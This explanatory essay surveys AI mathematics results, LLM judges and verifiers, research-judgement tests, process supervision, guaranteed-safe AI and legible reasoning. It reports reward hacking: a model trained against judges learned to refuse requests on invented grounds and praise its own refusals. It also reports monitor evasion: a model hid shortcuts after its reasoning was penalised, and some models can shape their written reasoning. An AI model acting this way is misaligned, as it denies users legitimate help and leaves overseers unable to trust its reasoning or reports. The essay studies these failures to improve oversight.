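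The Riemann hypothesis is less open to the charge that developers pick famous problems that turn out to be easy for AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who points out that people had named solving it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. This makes the result stronger evidence of what models can do, but doesn't help explain which parts of the process were necessary.

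A controlled experiment on Navier–Stokes would give the same model the same 130 billion tokens in several arrangements: independent attempts, communicating groups without staff guidance, and a pipeline designed by specialists in fluid equations. Each run might cost millions of dollars, and no researcher could repeat the original conditions now that the proof is public. The experiment would be much more practical for problems that cost $2,000 each.

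*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* contains the closest comparison so far. A basic Lean agent solved as many Erdős problems as an elaborate one, but both were general designs rather than ones specialists had built for a particular problem.

The proofs of 2026 therefore show that general models with enough computation can solve famous problems without a reasoning pipeline built for the subject, but not that such a pipeline would have done worse on the same budget. The November proof for Navier–Stokes is a reason to be cautious about drawing that second conclusion, because it combined AI with a strategy that specialists already favoured and gave a stronger theorem than the 10,000 agents had found in September.

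## Tasks without a reliable check, and structure kept for oversight

Lean can check a proof of any length, but no program can tell whether a research plan is worth a year's work. Search and reinforcement learning both need a score, so the methods behind the proofs of 2026 don't transfer directly to this kind of work. Developers often use language models as judges instead. Separately, some researchers want to keep hand-designed structure because people can inspect it.

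### Answers that can take several forms

Even a question with a known answer can be hard to mark automatically. Suppose the correct answer to a chemistry question is "sodium chloride", and a model answers "sodium chloride", "NaCl" and two wrong things in four attempts. A program that only compares text gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. By DeepSeek's formula, "NaCl" gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the wrong answers, so training discourages the reasoning behind a correct answer. With a judge that recognized "NaCl" as sodium chloride, its advantage would be +1.00.

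*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Each question came with a reference answer and a model's response that experts had marked. When the judges saw only the final answer and had to reply briefly, the best specialised verifier was right 89.07% of the time. Specialised verifiers tended to reject correct answers in unfamiliar forms. General models accepted more of these, but also more wrong answers.

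In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) collected 168 cases in which a rule-based checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer, such as a matrix or an inequality, matched the reference. Human reviewers found that o3 was right in 94.05% of them. The sample contains only disagreements, so it doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy, but it does show that a general model did better than hand-written rules at checking answers, as Sutton would expect.

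The preference for answers that are easy to mark can also make models look more capable than they are. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of multiple-choice questions, o3's score fell from 69.10% to 62.90% and Qwen3-235B's fell from 69.33% to 55.58%. Some drop is expected because a guess is less likely to be right without options, but in one solution Qwen had worked backwards from the options.

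### Training against a model's judgement

A story or a piece of advice has no reference answer. For such tasks, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a language model to reason about several answers and compare them, then used its comparisons as rewards. On instruction following, this worked better than a conventional reward model, which gives a score without reasoning.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied what happens when such training goes on for long enough. To detect when a model was fooling its judge, they treated a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, trained other models against those judges, and used gpt-oss-120b to score the results.

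Judges that scored without reasoning first failed, because the models being trained eventually got almost perfect scores from them while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Judges that reasoned before scoring, and were trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning, seemed to solve the problem, since the gold-standard scores kept rising.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that one model had learned to refuse requests on invented grounds and to add text praising the refusal. It did this in all 100 examples they inspected. The trick also worked on a separate writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% and Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%.

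More computation for the judge therefore made it a better copy of the gold standard, and the trained model learned to fool both. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was also a poor guide to how well it would hold up in training. Agreement here is on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance:

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold standard's marks during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
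| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Never became high |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned partly from the gold standard | 85.9 | Kept rising |

*VerifyBench* tests judges on answers that no model has optimised to score well with them, so a judge with a high score may still be unsafe to use in training.

A judge may also fail to score something that people want. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that after a model for Indian languages was trained against a judge, its use of the right script in tasks that called for English fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The model often copied the source text instead. Mixing automatically checked tasks back into the training didn't fix the problem, and the developers left this training stage out of the model they released.

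### Tests of research judgement

AI research includes some tasks with a reliable check and some without one. As an example of the first kind, Anthropic built automated researchers with Claude Opus 4.8, each of which tries to reduce one measurable failing in a small model. It searches the literature, proposes a method, trains the small model for about 30 minutes, looks at the benchmark result and tries again. Because the benchmark measures whether the fix works, the process doesn't rely on a person noticing the automated researcher's mistakes. But *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

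*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one such decision, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on the better proposal only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences they held confidently afterwards, and to an estimated 77% when the scores also had to differ by at least two points. On the 92 pairs of proposals that met both conditions, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time.

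If a model guesses on 92 pairs, the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 5.2 percentage points

so 60% is slightly less than two standard deviations above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, although both did very well at the olympiad. Almost all the models that Baig and colleagues tested scored within two standard deviations of chance. The set is too small to rank them, but there is no sign in it of the improvement seen in mathematics.

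TASTE measures agreement with experts, and the experts could be wrong. A model that spotted a real flaw in a popular proposal would lose a point for it. The filtering also removed the pairs on which researchers disagreed most, where better judgement may be most valuable.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a whole research project instead of one choice. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were each given the research question from a different unpublished paper, along with six days, $3,000 for model calls and a budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

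The agents had a check of sorts, because their instructions told them to get reviews from other AI systems. These AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. A better verifier might not have helped much, since the agents made poor use of the criticism they already had.

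Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and found nearly all the same faults, so the original harness was probably not the main cause.

### Whether better models will close the gap

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI transformative. Their main evidence is the study of the two papers, which all three helped conduct. It is much stronger evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing, because measuring growth requires giving the same open-ended tasks to successive generations of models. They plan to repeat such tests regularly with improved models and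 harnesses.

The opposing view is that better general models will close the gap, as they did in planning. Baig and colleagues think this could happen on TASTE. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on other pairs models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers its question. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) mentions broader analyses according to which AI is already better than human experts at directing its own research, and this ability has been doubling about every three months since the end of 2025.

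These results may be compatible because some open-ended choices can be checked quickly. A researcher who designs a machine-learning experiment can run it and see the result within hours, while the value of a research question may take years to become clear. Hall and Myers found a similar split in their own test in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

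However, *IdeaTaste* (2026) found almost the reverse. It gave AI agents the literature of several research communities up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with the papers people published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions a community went on to pursue, but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared, which suggests that these proposals did not differ from human work because they were better.

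These tests use different stand-ins for good research, so it is not surprising that their results differ. None has followed a large number of choices made by AI systems for long enough to see which ones succeeded. It is plausible that scaling will close the gap in work where experience eventually provides a score, but so far there is much less evidence for this than there is from mathematics.

### Supervising the process

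If nobody can check an answer, people can still check how a system reached it. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made this case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), while building an AI research assistant at the non-profit Ought. They call a system process-based if it follows steps that people understand and supervise, and outcome-based if it learns from the final result, however it gets there. Engineers couldn't launch a thousand versions of the James Webb Space Telescope and keep the best one. They trusted its design because they understood how its parts would work together.

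Stuhlmüller and Byun preferred process partly because many important tasks, such as long-range forecasts, don't produce outcomes in time for a system to learn from them. They also argued that a powerful system that learns only from outcomes may find ways to score well that its designers never wanted, as the models trained by Liu and colleagues later did. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought it mattered to start early because whichever approach became established would be hard to replace.

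Process reward models, which score each step of a system's reasoning, can be used for safety instead of performance. Making a system reason in steps that people recognise is valuable for oversight even if it lowers the score, so the bitter lesson doesn't refute this use. The lesson does imply a loss of performance, because the system cannot use better methods that people don't recognise.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how many errors get through:

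undetected errors = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − share of errors that reviewers catch)

Suppose an inspectable pipeline is right 80% of the time and reviewers catch three quarters of its errors, while an opaque model is right 90% of the time and reviewers catch none of its errors. Uncaught errors then make up 5% of the pipeline's answers and 10% of the opaque model's, so the pipeline is safer even though it is less accurate. If the opaque model improves to 97% accuracy, its uncaught errors fall to 3%, and the pipeline is both less accurate and less safe. To be safer again, the pipeline would need higher accuracy or reviewers who catch more than 85% of its errors.

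The calculation depends on the 97% figure, but people can measure an opaque model's accuracy only on tasks with known answers. A model that has learned to exploit its judge may do much worse where nobody can check, so a high score on mathematics is not enough to justify giving up inspection on, say, safety research.

Inspection also often benefits people other than those who pay for it. A company that uses the pipeline gets more wrong answers and has to employ reviewers, but if the errors they catch would mainly have hurt other people, those people get most of the benefit. A company comparing only its own costs would choose the opaque model with 90% accuracy, even though it lets twice as many errors through. Competition can therefore lead companies to remove structure worth keeping, unless liability, regulation or customers make them bear the cost of their errors.

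Reviewers' time is another limit. As computation gets cheaper, models produce longer reasoning, but people don't read any faster. If models do the reviewing, people again need a way to check the reviewers' judgments.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a different kind of structure, with three parts, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of failure.

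A simple case is an AI system that controls the gates of a dam. The world model states that the water level L changes each hour by the inflow minus the release, that inflow is at most 5 units, and that the gates can release up to 8. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100. It is enough to prove that the system releases at least L − 95 units whenever L is above 95, because the next level is then at most

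L + 5 − (L − 95) = 100

If L is 95 or less, it cannot pass 100 even if the gates stay closed for an hour. The controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as it provably obeys this rule. In this respect the framework fits the bitter lesson better than process supervision does, because it tests what a system does without prescribing how the system does it.

The human knowledge is in the other two parts, the world model and the specification, and both can be wrong. If a storm brings 12 units in an hour when the level is 98, the water reaches 102 because the gates can release only 8. The proof is still valid, but the world model is false. The specification also omits the people downstream, so a controller could satisfy it while releasing water fast enough to flood a village.

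An opaque controller that nobody can verify might generate more electricity than a verified one. The operator would then lose revenue by choosing the verified controller, while people living near the dam would benefit, much as with the pipeline and its reviewers. The loss is easier to justify here than with the pipeline, because the proof covers every case in the world model, while a reviewer may miss an error.

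A world model of a dam needs only a few equations, but one for an AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company would have to describe people. Sutton's essay warned against building in simple accounts of such things. Models could learn the world model and draft the specification, but people would then have to check both. The approach is much more promising for narrow systems whose behaviour people can already describe exactly, such as the cryptographic protections in Signal.

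### Readable reasoning under pressure

Both process supervision and ordinary monitoring depend on people being able to follow what a model writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model to write solutions that people can follow. In a game based on grade-school mathematics, a strong model, the prover, writes solutions for a much smaller verifier. The prover is rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when its role is "helpful" and wrong ones when its role is "sneaky". The verifier then learns from both kinds of solution, and the game repeats.

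Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people working under time pressure became better at judging the helpful solutions. By contrast, OpenAI reported that people made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from a model heavily optimised only for correct answers. But that model also solved more problems than the one trained to be readable, a difference Kirchner and colleagues called a "legibility tax".

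The game needs tasks with known answers, because the rewards depend on which solutions are correct. It shows that a model can be trained to write readable solutions when they can be checked, but does not show whether the model would also do so on tasks without a check.

Google found out by accident what can happen when a reward touches a model's reasoning in a less careful way. In a small training run, which was not part of any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives these changes over the run:

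| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, 100 shortcuts at the start became 126, and the number the model took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to about 46. Somebody who monitored only the reasoning would have seen far fewer suspicious words and might have concluded that the model was improving. The penalty on reasoning is the likely cause, because the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without it.

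Some models can also shape their written reasoning on request. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model, but that nobody knew at its release because the test for it did not exist yet.

A hand-designed pipeline that makes a model write out a plan, a list of evidence and a conclusion looks transparent, but the model doesn't necessarily reach its conclusion from what it has written. Training that rewards plans reviewers like can then teach the model to write more appealing plans without changing what it does.

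### Correctness without understanding

People usually learn that a theorem is true and why it is true from the same proof. Mathematicians know from the Riemann proof that the theorem is true, but even Alpöge has not mastered the whole argument. A readable proof would also have given mathematicians ideas to use elsewhere.

This loss doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, because a statement of a few lines contains everything the proof has to establish. A hand-designed pipeline that required familiar steps would have made the argument easier to follow but no more certain, and might have prevented the search from finding the proof.

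Nobody can write down in a few lines everything that a plan for making an AI system safe should achieve. The specification will leave things out, as one for a dam might omit the safety of the village below it. People have to read the reasons for the plan to discover these omissions. If they can't follow those reasons, a machine-checked proof shows only that the plan meets an incomplete specification.
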